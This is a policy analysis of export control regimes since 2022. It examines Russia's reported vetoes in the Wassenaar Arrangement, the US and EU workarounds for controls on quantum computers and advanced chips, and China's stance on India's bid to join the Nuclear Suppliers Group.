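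A year later, the Indian chair announced a new control on equipment for making certain electronic components, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023). The chair did not mention any failures, but Brockmann and Héau report that members could not agree on controls for key emerging technologies despite several years of discussion.

Members agreed to some additions even in those fields. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) lists two new controls, one of which covers technology for producing the metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing. Members also clarified an entry on substrates, the base material on which manufacturers build chips.

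In 2025 the Japanese chair announced no new controls. Members still approved 40 recommendations from their technical experts, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). It is hard to judge whether that is many, because nobody has published how many recommendations failed in 2025 or how many of the 105 proposals succeeded in 2022. An update can also either loosen or tighten a control, and the chairs rarely indicate which.

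### The proposals that failed

The best-attested case concerns quantum technology. Brockmann and Héau write that Russia reportedly blocked a US proposal to control certain quantum technologies. They cite a public interview with Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls. Estevez was well placed to know what had happened, but he was also a critic of Wassenaar. Brockmann and Héau cite the same interview as an example of American doubts about its effectiveness.

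The evidence that Russia blocked controls on chipmaking equipment is weaker. In March 2023 the Netherlands announced national controls on equipment for manufacturing advanced semiconductors, and indicated that it would propose similar controls in Wassenaar, along with controls on the related software and technology. The Dutch trade minister predicted that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal. SIPRI has since confirmed that members discussed semiconductor controls in Wassenaar without adopting them, but it does not say what happened to the Dutch proposal.

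For advanced chips, the best guide to what was blocked is the EU's 2025 update to its own control list, which added a separate series of entries for items that had not gained consensus in the clubs. These include quantum computers and chips with a total processing performance (a measure of peak computing power) of at least 6,000, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), by the law firm Akin, also mentions lithography and etching equipment, high-temperature coatings and 3D printing machines, but it summarizes the whole update and does not separate the items the clubs had agreed on from those they had not.

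The EU's entries are evidence that consensus failed. Whether Russia was responsible is a further question, on which the sources differ in how much they claim:

- The University of Liège (2025) describes the extra items only as ones that members could not unanimously agree.
- In a white paper of January 2024, the European Commission referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.
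- A briefing by the European Parliament's research service goes further and attributes the blocking to Russia directly. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) summarises it and lists advanced computing circuits among the technologies the EU added.
- SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, in the edition covering 2025, attributes the failure of "several control list additions" to a Russian veto.

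None of these accounts identifies the government that proposed the controls on advanced chips.

Wassenaar's chairs announced additions to the control list in 2022, 2023 and 2024. This contradicts the broadest claim about Russia's blocking, Akin's statement that it has "consistently vetoed additions" since the invasion. Bromley and Maletta, writing for SIPRI, are more accurate in saying that members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022.

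### Montenegro's application

Russia has reportedly also used its veto over membership. Montenegro began trying to join Wassenaar about ten years ago and says it meets all the formal conditions. In a government document, it complains that Russia has for some time obstructed the admission of new members, according to *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), The Geopost's reprint of a Radio Free Europe report.

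Russia has given no public reason. Its embassy did not answer when Radio Free Europe asked whether Moscow was blocking the application and why. Russia's relations with Montenegro have been tense for more than a decade, according to the report, mainly over Montenegro's accession to NATO and later the invasion of Ukraine. A grievance over NATO would explain a veto, but Moscow has not confirmed this motive, and the accusation comes from the applicant.

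Other applicants are waiting too. The European Commission reports that one member has blocked Albania, also a NATO state, but does not name it. A military analyst told Radio Free Europe that Serbia is on the waiting list, although it has much closer relations with Moscow than Montenegro does. If he is right, either Russia objects to new members in general, as the Montenegrin document suggests, or another member objects to Serbia.

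Wassenaar stopped growing before the war, having last admitted a state in 2017. The other clubs have stopped growing too: the NSG last admitted a member in 2013, the MTCR in 2016 and the Australia Group, where Russia has no vote, in 2018. Montenegro might well have joined Wassenaar by now without the Russian veto, but the halt across all four clubs must have other causes as well.

The practical loss from Montenegro's exclusion is small. Its laws already refer to both Wassenaar lists, and the analyst praised its export reports. But it lacks a seat, a vote and access to the other members' confidential information. The delay also matters to its bid to join the EU, since the Commission monitors its progress towards Wassenaar membership and recently found no progress.

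### Chairs and public statements in the other clubs

The dispute has extended to routine matters in the MTCR and the NSG, neither of which could agree on a public statement after its 2022 or 2023 plenary. The MTCR's Swiss chair of 2022 instead published a short message for the club's 35th anniversary and later a report in the chair's own name. In 2023, the NSG's incoming Brazilian chair used a page on the group's website instead. Wassenaar avoided the problem because its chair issues the annual statement, so members do not have to agree on the text.

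Russia chaired the MTCR in 2021–22 and kept up its official visits to non-members after invading Ukraine, beginning with Belarus a week after the invasion. Almost as soon as the war started, most of the other members, including those who led the working groups, stopped cooperating with the Russian chair. They therefore caused some of that year's disruption themselves, in protest, though the technical experts kept meeting.

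The more lasting dispute is over who should chair. Brockmann and Héau report that Russia prevented agreement on future chairs and would accept only a few states. Clubs used to struggle to find volunteers, but by 2023 members were rejecting some of those who volunteered. Brazil chaired both the MTCR and the NSG for much of the same period. The MTCR had no agreed successor for 2024–25, and the dispute over the chair prevented it from holding a plenary in 2025. Brazil stayed on as interim chair until members met in France in May. The UK Government, which reports this, doesn't say which members were on which side. Brockmann and Héau also allow that Russia may not have acted alone, writing that "one or a small number of participating states" blocked consensus.

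They extend the point about chairs to all three clubs that include Russia, but it fits Wassenaar poorly. Italy took the chair for 2024, Japan for 2025 and South Korea for 2026, and all three have sanctioned Russia. The Netherlands has chaired the Experts Group since the start of 2025. Members also agreed in 2022 to appoint György Molnár, a Hungarian ambassador, as head of the secretariat. Russia has evidently not tried hard, if at all, to stop Wassenaar from functioning.

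The NSG has also kept functioning. In 2022 it completed a review of the document that explains its guidelines and role, and made two small technical changes to its dual-use list. In 2023 it added controls on three processes used to make heavy water, which some types of reactor need. Its members met again in Cape Town in July 2025.

### Is Russia the cause?

Members' deliberations are confidential, so outsiders depend on what participants choose to disclose. Most participants who have spoken are Western officials in dispute with Russia, and some later accounts probably repeat earlier ones, so the number of sources blaming Russia is weaker evidence than it seems. SIPRI's judgement deserves more weight than most because its researchers follow the clubs closely and have addressed meetings of the MTCR and the Australia Group. SIPRI wrote in its chapter on 2023 that Russia "reportedly" blocked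 the American quantum proposals, but by the edition covering 2025 it described a Russian veto as a fact.

The strongest alternative explanation is that new entries are slow in any case. In October 2022, Wassenaar's secretariat gave a presentation on the proposals then under discussion, which included quantum technologies, 3D printing, communications interception and drone jamming. Brockmann, drawing on that presentation, expected these proposals to need more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation". He adds that controls on emerging technologies are inherently hard to write because the technology may overtake the agreed thresholds.

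Delay becomes a less convincing explanation each year. Junusova and Reinsch estimate that a new entry takes up to three years. Members were discussing quantum technologies by October 2022 at the latest, so on that estimate they should have reached agreement by the December 2025 plenary. The Dutch announcement on chipmaking equipment came in March 2023, so the three years ended in March 2026, after that plenary. The December 2026 meeting is therefore the first at which a failure to agree on chipmaking equipment would clearly exceed the usual delay. But three years is a rough upper estimate, and a difficult subject could take longer even if no member vetoed it.

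Comparing Wassenaar's record since 2022 with its earlier record is also of limited use. The group held no plenaries in 2020 or 2021, so the two years before the invasion were not typical. A fair comparison would need the number of proposals and adoptions, broken down by subject, for several years before 2020 and for the years since 2022, but the public figures since 2022 are not enough to calculate even a total.

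The United States itself is another possible cause. The US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and, according to a report quoted by SIPRI, "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments". A proposal needs specialists who can defend its technical details and negotiate changes. If fewer American specialists attended, American proposals had less chance of adoption in 2025 whatever Russia did, which might help to explain why that year's chair had no new controls to announce.

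The American cutback cannot explain the earlier failures, though. The Commission was already citing reports of Russian blocking in January 2024, when the Biden administration still actively supported the clubs. By 23 May 2025, barely two months after the reported travel restrictions, the EU's member states had committed, outside the clubs, to the controls on quantum computers and advanced chips, so they must have given up on consensus some time before.

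That commitment is also the best evidence that Russia's objection made a difference. Of Wassenaar's 42 members, 26 belong to the EU, and by accepting the controls elsewhere they showed that they were not blocking them. SIPRI reports that a growing number of other states have also adopted such controls. This doesn't prove that Wassenaar would have adopted them without Russia, because each of the 15 members besides Russia and the EU states, including India, South Africa and Türkiye, also has a veto. A government with its own doubts could have kept quiet while Russia took the blame.

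Russia's motives are mostly guesswork. One plausible motive is to avoid wider sanctions. In 2022 the United States, the EU and their partners drew partly on the clubs' control lists to decide which goods to deny Russia, so each new entry might add to what Russia cannot buy. But that would also have been a reason to block the additions Russia accepted, such as supersonic flight technology, and its opponents can restrict sales to Russia without any list. Unlike the accepted proposals, the blocked ones concern quantum computing and semiconductors, where the United States was also tightening its controls on China. Russia may have been unwilling to support that effort by agreeing to common controls, but none of the published accounts quotes a Russian official who says so.

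A Russian veto is the most likely reason the quantum proposals had not passed by the end of 2025. It is also a likely reason for the failure on chips and chipmaking equipment, though the evidence there is thinner and a slow process could account for part of the delay. Russia and the American cutback may both have contributed to the lack of any new controls in 2025, but nothing published so far shows how much each contributed.

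### The club without Russia

If Russia were the main cause of the trouble elsewhere, the Australia Group, which it never joined, should have had a better few years.

The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, has been able to criticise it publicly. The group strongly condemned Russia's actions in 2022, when the MTCR and the NSG could not publish anything on behalf of all their members. In July 2025, according to the chair's statement (Australia Group 2025), its members deplored the use of riot control agents as a method of warfare against Ukraine and expressed grave concern at the alleged use of chloropicrin, a choking agent. They also named Russia, alongside Iran and North Korea, as a country whose proliferation activities they had discussed. It is hard to imagine Russia consenting to such a text. The group held its plenary as usual in June 2026 and again issued a public statement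 (Australia Group 2026).

It has also kept its lists up to date. In 2022 members added four marine toxins and deleted cholera toxin. In 2023 they added dipropylamine, which can be used to make chemical weapons, and set a minimum detection limit for the controlled types of toxic gas monitor. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports small updates in all four clubs in 2024. Members agreed on further additions in 2025.

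But part of the contrast comes from the clubs' rules. Australia permanently chairs the Australia Group and runs its secretariat, so members can't obstruct an annual choice of chair. The group's public statement, like Wassenaar's, comes from the chair. If the MTCR and the NSG had worked this way, Russia would have had fewer opportunities to hold up their business. If Russia had never joined the MTCR, its members would still have had to agree on a chair each year, though probably more easily.

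The comparison of list entries is even weaker evidence. The Australia Group's additions were small, and so were those Wassenaar adopted with Russia participating. A test of whether Russia's absence makes larger steps possible would require a proposal in the Australia Group as contentious as controls on advanced chips, and the group's recent additions don't include one. Most of its work concerns particular chemicals, pathogens and equipment, and it supports two treaties that already ban chemical and biological weapons. Chips and quantum computers have large civilian markets, and no treaty prohibits their military use. Even allied governments that readily agree to control a toxin may disagree for commercial reasons about controlling a chip.

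The Australia Group's record therefore supports only the conclusion that a club without Russia found it easier to speak publicly about the war and to keep its meetings on schedule. It does not show whether Wassenaar without Russia would have listed advanced chips, because the Australia Group deals with goods such as toxins and precursor chemicals.

The two clubs also treat non-members differently. While an unnamed member blocked Albania's entry to Wassenaar, Albania declared itself an adherent of the Australia Group in May 2025. To become an adherent, a state only has to notify the chair, without a vote of the members, and it can then receive additional information and assistance. Few states have done this, and Kazakhstan was the only adherent at the end of 2023.

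### What still works

The Experts Group, which does Wassenaar's technical work, has kept meeting throughout the war. Specialists also keep in informal contact with their counterparts in the MTCR and the NSG so that the three clubs' lists do not diverge by accident. Even the MTCR, which held no plenary in 2025, continued to discuss technical proposals.

Members also still exchange information each year on arms transfers, on risky build-ups in particular regions and on how they license exports and enforce their controls, according to the chairs' statements. Russia takes part in the club, and it is unclear from the statements how frank members are in its presence. British officials used the 2025 plenary to condemn Russia's war and the support that China and North Korea give it. Members have also updated the club's guidance on the most sensitive items, on checking the final user of an export,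 on arms shipments between third countries and on companies' compliance programmes. Some of this guidance had not changed for more than ten years.

A veto in Wassenaar also affects countries outside its 42 members, because some of them follow its control lists. Wassenaar helps countries such as Montenegro do this by holding detailed technical briefings for outsiders. It resumed these in 2023 after a five-year gap, and nearly 20 partners attended, including some major arms exporters and importers. It held another in 2025. Because the lists omit quantum computers and the most powerful chips, a country that copies them will have no controls on these items unless its government adds its own.

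## How other members adopted the blocked controls without Russia

Under the policy known as "Wassenaar minus one", Russia keeps its seat in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the other members write the controls it blocks into their own laws. Two mechanisms link these national rules: an American licence exception from September 2024, and a separate series of entries that the EU added to its control list in November 2025 and extended in November 2026. At least 33 of Wassenaar's 42 members now control quantum computers, which the club's own list omits, but they agree less on other items.

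According to Junusova and Reinsch of CSIS, serious debate began in January 2024, when American and European officials discussed the idea in their joint Trade and Technology Council. Several governments acted before there was a common plan. France imposed national controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors on 2 February, and the United Kingdom followed in March and Canada in June. Norway, which acted in October, argued that buyers can get around such controls unless as many countries as possible adopt the same ones.

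### The American licence exception

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, issued its rule on 6 September 2024 after long discussions with other governments. The rule covers certain chipmaking, quantum and 3D printing items, and works as follows:

1. The bureau adds an item to the US control list. Most of the new entries have numbers in the 900s, to distinguish them from entries that the clubs have agreed.
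2. Exporters then need a licence to send the item to any country, including an ally.
3. The bureau waives the licence for countries that have adopted an equivalent control on the same item. It lists them item by item in a public table.
4. For everyone else, the bureau decides on each application. It presumes approval for a group that, as Barker (2024) explains in *Commerce implements export controls on semiconductor additive manufacturing and quantum computing items*, contains Wassenaar's members except Russia, Malta and very few others. It presumes denial for a group that includes China and Russia, and judges the remaining countries case by case.

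Eight countries qualified at the start: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom. The first table, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), had 24 entries, though some cover software or know-how for an item listed elsewhere in the table. Denmark and Finland qualified later that September, Norway in November, and the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia on 2 December. By then, 14 partner countries had qualified and the table had 26 entries.

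A country qualifies only for the items it controls, so the number of partners varies widely by item, as these examples from the Bureau of Industry and Security's December table show.

| Item | Partners that qualified by 2 December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers | All 14 |
| Certain dry etching tools for chipmaking | All 14 |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors, used in the newest chips | 13 (all but New Zealand) |
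| Masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which carry the pattern of a chip | 5 |
| Certain 3D printing equipment | 5 |

Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom were the only countries that qualified for all 26 entries, and the same five qualified for both of the last two items. Germany and Japan had not qualified for either of those two items. South Korea, a Wassenaar member and one of the world's largest chipmakers, was not in the table. A country not listed for an item may still have its own control that the bureau has not recognised as equivalent.

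The exception gives other governments only a modest reason to adopt the controls. Most allied buyers could expect a licence anyway, so the main gain is less paperwork. When the Bureau of Industry and Security added Denmark and Finland and widened Japan's eligibility, it estimated this would save about 50 submissions. Junusova and Reinsch mention a stronger pressure, which is that the United States may go back to applying its own rules to companies abroad if partners do not adopt equivalent controls.

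The Trump administration kept the exception but seems to have done little to extend it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* (2025) shows that it was still in the regulations in December 2025. The bureau's website still had the December 2024 table in July 2025. The legal text, in the bureau's *§ 740.24 Implemented Export Control (IEC)* (2025), still cited the September 2024 version in April 2025.

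The 26 entries do not include the most powerful AI chips. The United States controls those under separate rules, which grew out of its October 2022 measures against China.

### The EU's 500 series

The EU faced a legal obstacle that the United States did not. Its dual-use regulation allows the European Commission to update the common control list only to reflect commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the clubs or made by ratifying a treaty. As long as Russia blocked a control, Wassenaar made no decision that the Commission could copy into the list.

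Each member state could still control the item nationally. The regulation also allows a government to require licences for items on another member state's national list, once the Commission has published that list. VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023) describes the first such publication, which contained Dutch and Spanish lists with items related to chipmaking and quantum computers. But other member states did not have to apply these controls, so goods could still leave the EU through one with looser rules.

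In January 2024 the Commission proposed a way around Russia's veto, and that May the member states' ministers called for further analysis of an act for "temporarily introducing new items", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*. On 23 May 2025 all 27 member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these commitments as enough to adopt the controls without a new law, although Wassenaar itself had not adopted them.

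This is a generous reading of the regulation. Cyprus, one of the 27, does not belong to Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted anything as a member. But neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objected within the two months allowed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) took effect on 15 November 2025 and set no end date for the additions. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025) notes that the EU list had never before included items that the clubs had not agreed on. The new items are numbered separately, in the 500 series.

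In its memorandum on the update, the European Commission also blamed Russia's behaviour for how few changes the clubs made in 2024.

The member states recorded a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026, and the resulting update took effect on 20 November. It mainly adds data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment, such as tools for inspecting EUV masks and cleaning individual wafers. It also covers items unrelated to semiconductors, including 3D printers for explosives and certain gas turbine technology, according to the National Law Review. The second update took effect 219 days after the member states recorded their commitments, compared with 176 days for the first.

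The new entries also widen the EU's ban on selling dual-use goods to Russia, because EU sanctions define those goods by reference to the EU list. If Russia used its veto in Wassenaar to avoid this, the veto has failed in the EU's case.

The mechanism could still break down inside the EU. All 27 governments accepted the commitments of May 2025, but the Commission would have had a much weaker legal basis if one had refused. The Commission's power to amend the list also had a five-year term, starting on 9 September 2021. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) argued for tacitly extending that power by another five years.

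### Which chips the EU controls

The EU's threshold for chips uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure that the United States introduced for its own chip controls. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. If a chip runs at several precisions, the highest result counts. The threshold in the 2025 update is 6,000.

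The 2026 update adds chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only the logic parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. Chips with a high performance density have a lot of computing power for their size, and without this rule buyers could combine many of them to replace a more powerful chip. This second rule covers only chips designed for data centres.

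Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020 that companies have used widely to train AI models, shows the effect of the change. By Nvidia's published figures, it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and has an area of 826 square millimetres:

- **TPP:** 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is below 6,000, so the 2025 entry did not cover it.
- **Performance density:** 4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04, which is just above 5.92, so the 2026 entry does.

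The United States has controlled the A100 since 2022, and in 2023 it set its TPP threshold at 4,800. So for the year between the two EU updates, American controls covered the A100 but the EU's 500 series did not. American rules also apply when someone re-exports such a chip from Europe, so the gap mattered more for any comparable chip outside American jurisdiction.

### How long the workaround took

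The delay is easiest to measure for quantum computers. No public source gives the date of the blocked proposal, but in October 2022 Wassenaar's secretariat presented quantum technologies as a subject under discussion. Counting from that month gives the minimum delay.

| Date | Step | Months since October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Wassenaar's members are discussing controls on quantum technologies | 0 |
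| By November 2023 | The Commission has published the Dutch and Spanish national lists, which include quantum items | 13 |
| February 2024 | France adopts national controls | 16 |
| September 2024 | The United States adopts its controls and the licence exception | 23 |
| May 2025 | All 27 EU states have accepted the commitments | 31 |
| November 2025 | The EU control takes effect | 37 |

The EU control therefore took effect at least 37 months after the proposal and 21 months after the French one. Russia's veto caused at most part of that delay, because the EU usually takes about 11 months to copy what Wassenaar decides at its December plenary. If members had agreed on the quantum controls in December 2022, the EU would have had them around November 2023, two years earlier than it did. Agreement in December 2023 would have saved one year, and agreement in December 2024 would have saved no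 time. Agreement could have come that late even without a veto, since new entries can take up to three years.

The veto delayed the EU's controls on quantum computers by at most two years, and possibly not at all. A country that copies only Wassenaar's list is still waiting for those controls, so its delay is longer.

### How much of the gap is closed

The count of at least 33 members for quantum computers combines the two mechanisms. It consists of the 26 EU states in Wassenaar, the United States, and the six non-EU countries that qualified for the American exception on that item (Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom). These 33 members include most of the club's main technology exporters.

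The EU list did the most to get smaller members to adopt the controls. Only eight EU states had qualified for the American exception by December 2024. Some of the other 18 EU states in Wassenaar may have had controls that Washington had not recognised, but all of them have had to apply the EU list since November 2025.

That leaves Argentina, India, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine, besides Russia. Some of these countries may have adopted controls that neither mechanism records. South Korea is probably the most important of the eight for advanced chips, because it produces the most.

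Junusova and Reinsch count the participation of India and Türkiye among Wassenaar's strengths, but controls adopted outside the club do not bind either country. If they do not adopt the same controls, European and American companies still need a licence to sell them the items, so they do not automatically become an open route to Russia or China. But a buyer in India or Türkiye could resell an item without a licence from its own government, and local companies could export their own products freely. Neither country is a leading supplier of the most advanced chipmaking tools, so resale is the greater risk for now.

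Differences among the states that have adopted controls may matter as much. Even within the EU, Spain, the Netherlands and Finland still had national lists beyond the common one in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). The EU's 2026 update removed a general control on the technology for developing, producing and using quantum computers, but kept controls on the technology for some key components. The American list of December 2024 had an entry for quantum computer technology, and all 14 partners qualified for at least part of it. The EU could remove its control without the agreement of other states, which a club would have required.

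Business groups disagree about the remedy. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that the difficulty of adding items to Wassenaar's control lists had led to more unilateral decisions, even within the EU. The German engineering association VDMA wanted Wassenaar's members to implement the proposals they had discussed, including any that Russia vetoed. Some Swedish industry groups preferred a separate EU regime.

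The workaround also lacks Wassenaar's system for reporting refusals, because that system covers only items on the club's list. Unless governments have agreed to share refusals in some other way, one could unknowingly approve a sale that another has just refused. The published rules of the American exception cover which countries have matching controls but do not require those countries to report licensing decisions to one another.

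Because of these weaknesses, the workaround does not fully replace a Wassenaar decision. Still, Russia has delayed but not prevented common controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools among most of the leading suppliers. The result is less certain for the most powerful AI chips. The EU and the United States control them, but the American exception does not cover them, so there is no comparable table of other countries' rules.

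### Does the workaround still need the club?

So far the other members have used Wassenaar to draft many of the controls they could not adopt there. SIPRI says that the controls that states adopted because of the Russian veto covered items "proposed and discussed within the WA". This saved work because specialists from many countries had already debated the technical details, and governments that wanted the same control had a common text to start from.

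The EU also depends on Wassenaar legally. The 500 series rests on commitments that member states made as members of the club. If they left or dissolved it, the Commission could no longer justify additions in this way, and the EU would probably have to amend its regulation. The United States needs Wassenaar less because it can write controls under its own law. But American law also obliges the government to try to get the new items added to the relevant club's list, so the bureau could not simply give up on Wassenaar when it issued the 2024 rule.

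The chip thresholds of 2026 suggest that governments can also take the text of their controls from outside Wassenaar. The figures of 1,600 and 5.92 match those in the American chip rules of 2023, which the United States adopted on its own. The European Commission still presents the latest additions as commitments made within Wassenaar, according to The Brussels Times, and members may well have discussed them there.

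Drafting in Wassenaar also has a drawback, because Russia attends the technical meetings. It can learn of the other members' proposed controls months or years before their national rules take effect, which gives Russian buyers time to stock up on anything sanctions do not already cover. A smaller group could keep its drafts from Russia, but it would lose the comments of members such as India and Türkiye, whose cooperation it would need later.

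## China and India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The NSG's members cannot admit India without China's consent, whereas Wassenaar's other members could adopt controls without Russia's. India applied in May 2016, and the group has still not decided. China argues that applicants should first join the NPT, which India refuses to do, but the group's text makes NPT membership a factor to consider, not a condition. China has also tied India's case to Pakistan's. Several other members had doubts about admitting India too. India can already import nuclear goods for its civilian programme under an exemption that the whole group, including China, approved in 2008.

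### The exemption of 2008

The suppliers formed the group in response to India's nuclear test of May 1974, which India called peaceful. *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2024), by Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that Canada's agreement to supply the reactor involved may have permitted a peaceful explosion, but the American agreement to supply the reactor's heavy water did not. It also says that the group regarded India and Pakistan as main targets of its controls from the beginning.

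For three decades India condemned the group as an unjust cartel. India changed its mind in the 2000s, when the Bush administration offered it nuclear cooperation as part of a partnership meant to counterbalance China. The main obstacle to this cooperation was the group's requirement for full-scope safeguards, which Washington had promoted. Since 1992 the group had required recipient countries to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, but India kept its military facilities closed.

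The United States therefore asked the other members for an exemption. They met in Vienna in August 2008 but agreed only to keep talking, according to Firstpost, an Indian news site. Two weeks later they met again and adopted the exemption by consensus. It allows members to sell India nuclear and dual-use goods for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. India had agreed to separate these facilities from its military ones, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the group's guidelines. The members promised to report approved sales to one another. They also agreed that the exemption did not make India a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

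China could have blocked India's 2008 exemption. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) lists China among the governments at the September meeting but does not explain its position. Hibbs reports that Washington put direct pressure on some members but does not name them. China may also have had less to lose from the exemption than from India's membership. The exemption let India buy nuclear goods but gave it no vote, whereas membership would give it a permanent veto over the group's decisions, including any on Pakistan. This is only a guess, but it would explain why China accepted the exemption and later resisted India's application.

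### The application and the Seoul plenary

India applied between 10 and 15 May 2016, depending on the account, and Pakistan applied within days. Participants cited by Hibbs said China had encouraged Pakistan to match India's moves.

The group called an extraordinary meeting in Vienna for 9 June. On 3 June John Kerry, the US secretary of state, wrote to several governments that seemed sceptical and asked them to "agree not to block consensus on Indian admission". Four days later, China's ambassador in Vienna, Shi Zhongjun, objected in a letter to any formal discussion of the new applications at that meeting or at the annual plenary in Seoul later that month. He called NPT membership "one of the prerequisite factors". Kimball's *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (2016) quotes both letters.

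India lobbied hard for admission. Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Switzerland and Mexico partly to win their support, and his foreign secretary flew to Beijing and then Seoul. On 23 June, Modi appealed to President Xi Jinping at a summit in Tashkent. In Seoul that day, the Chinese delegation spent five hours trying to keep India's application off the agenda, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. The members then held a three-hour evening session on how states outside the NPT might take part in the group. The plenary ended the next day with an agreement to continue that discussion.

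Wang Qun, China's chief negotiator, said after the talks that India's membership had never been on the agenda. India's foreign ministry replied that the talks were "certainly not hypothetical" and blamed "one country" for procedural hurdles.

Accounts also differ on how hard the United States tried. Kimball describes a high-level American lobbying effort, but The Wire found Washington largely invisible compared with 2008, when President George W. Bush led the campaign himself.

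### The search for criteria and the bid in 2026

After the Seoul meeting, the members asked their outgoing chair, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Mariano Grossi, to look for common ground. He worked closely with American officials to draw up criteria that could apply to every future candidate, including Pakistan. According to Hibbs, one member, which he does not name, objected on procedural grounds, and others suspected that the proposal favoured India over Pakistan.

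Relations between China and India improved after Modi and Xi met in Wuhan in 2018, but at the time of the June 2019 plenary China still wanted a plan for all non-NPT states before the group considered any one of them. The Wire reported that China's foreign ministry spokesman said this meant "there is no blocking of India." The members again failed to agree in 2023, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024).

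Participants reported in 2024 that neither India nor China, on Pakistan's behalf, was pushing for a decision. American officials told Hibbs that India had become less interested in joining soon during Donald Trump's first term and had not strongly urged the Biden administration to revive its bid. The July 2025 plenary produced only a short statement, *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025), which does not mention the applications. Six days later the Indian government told parliament that its bid remained under consideration and that it had no plan to sign the NPT.

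The application was still pending in February 2026, according to the EurAsian Times (2026). The India Gazette reported that Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership when Modi visited in June. Modi and Xi met again in September, when India hosted the summit of the Brics group of emerging economies. Business Standard's *Managing expectations* (2026) described the summit as a chance for the two countries to mend ties, not to reset them.

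### Is NPT membership a condition?

In Seoul, Wang described NPT membership as a "must" and said that the rule came from the group as a whole, not from China. The group's published text does not support him. The members adopted their guidance on new applicants in 2001, three years before China joined, and the current version appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). It begins: "The following factors, among others, should be considered". A new member should:

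- be able to supply goods on the group's lists, or have them pass through its territory
- follow the guidelines
- have a legally based system of export controls
- belong to the NPT, one of five regional treaties on nuclear-weapon-free zones, or "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement", and comply with it fully
- support international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction

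The fourth item also mentions full-scope safeguards, "as appropriate". The NPT is therefore a factor to consider, which a candidate can satisfy through another treaty. Brazil joined the group in 1996, two years before it joined the NPT, but it already belonged to the Latin American treaty and had accepted full-scope safeguards.

India has a weaker case than Brazil had, because it belongs to none of the listed treaties. Its supporters could argue that its 2008 commitments are equivalent, but those do not open its weapons programme to inspection. India does not meet the fourth factor on any ordinary reading, though the members may admit it anyway. Hibbs writes that the 2001 guidance was deliberately ambiguous so that members could decide on what basis to admit a candidate.

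China also benefits from members' freedom to give each factor as much weight as they like, because under the consensus rule one objection is enough to block an applicant. So although China has misdescribed the text, it has not broken any of the group's rules by refusing to admit a state outside the NPT.

### China's argument and India's reply

China's central argument is reasonable. The group regularly describes the NPT as the cornerstone of efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, and did so again at its Seoul plenary. China argues that members should first decide whether to admit states outside the treaty, then agree on terms that apply equally to all such states, and only then consider individual applications. Its spokeswoman said during the plenary that the door was open to these states if the members changed the criteria.

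India answers that the group settled this question in 2008, when it exempted India from its restrictions on nuclear trade. The exemption's opening paragraph commits members to the "widest possible implementation" of the NPT's provisions and objectives, so India sees no conflict between the treaty and its closer ties with the group. But the exemption did not decide whether India could join, and the members took care not to recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state.

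India also wants the group to judge its application on its merits. Under criteria for all non-NPT states, India would be judged by the same standard as Pakistan, whose leading nuclear procurement agent, Abdul Qadeer Khan, passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India does not regard joining the NPT as a realistic alternative. The treaty recognises only states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India would have to give up its weapons to join.

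The best precedent for admitting India is France, which helped found the group in 1975 and belonged to it for about 17 years before joining the NPT in 1992. This shows that the group can work with a member outside the treaty. But France, unlike India, was a founder whose cooperation the others needed, and it took part long before the group wrote its guidance on new members. France could also join the NPT later without giving up its weapons, which India cannot do.

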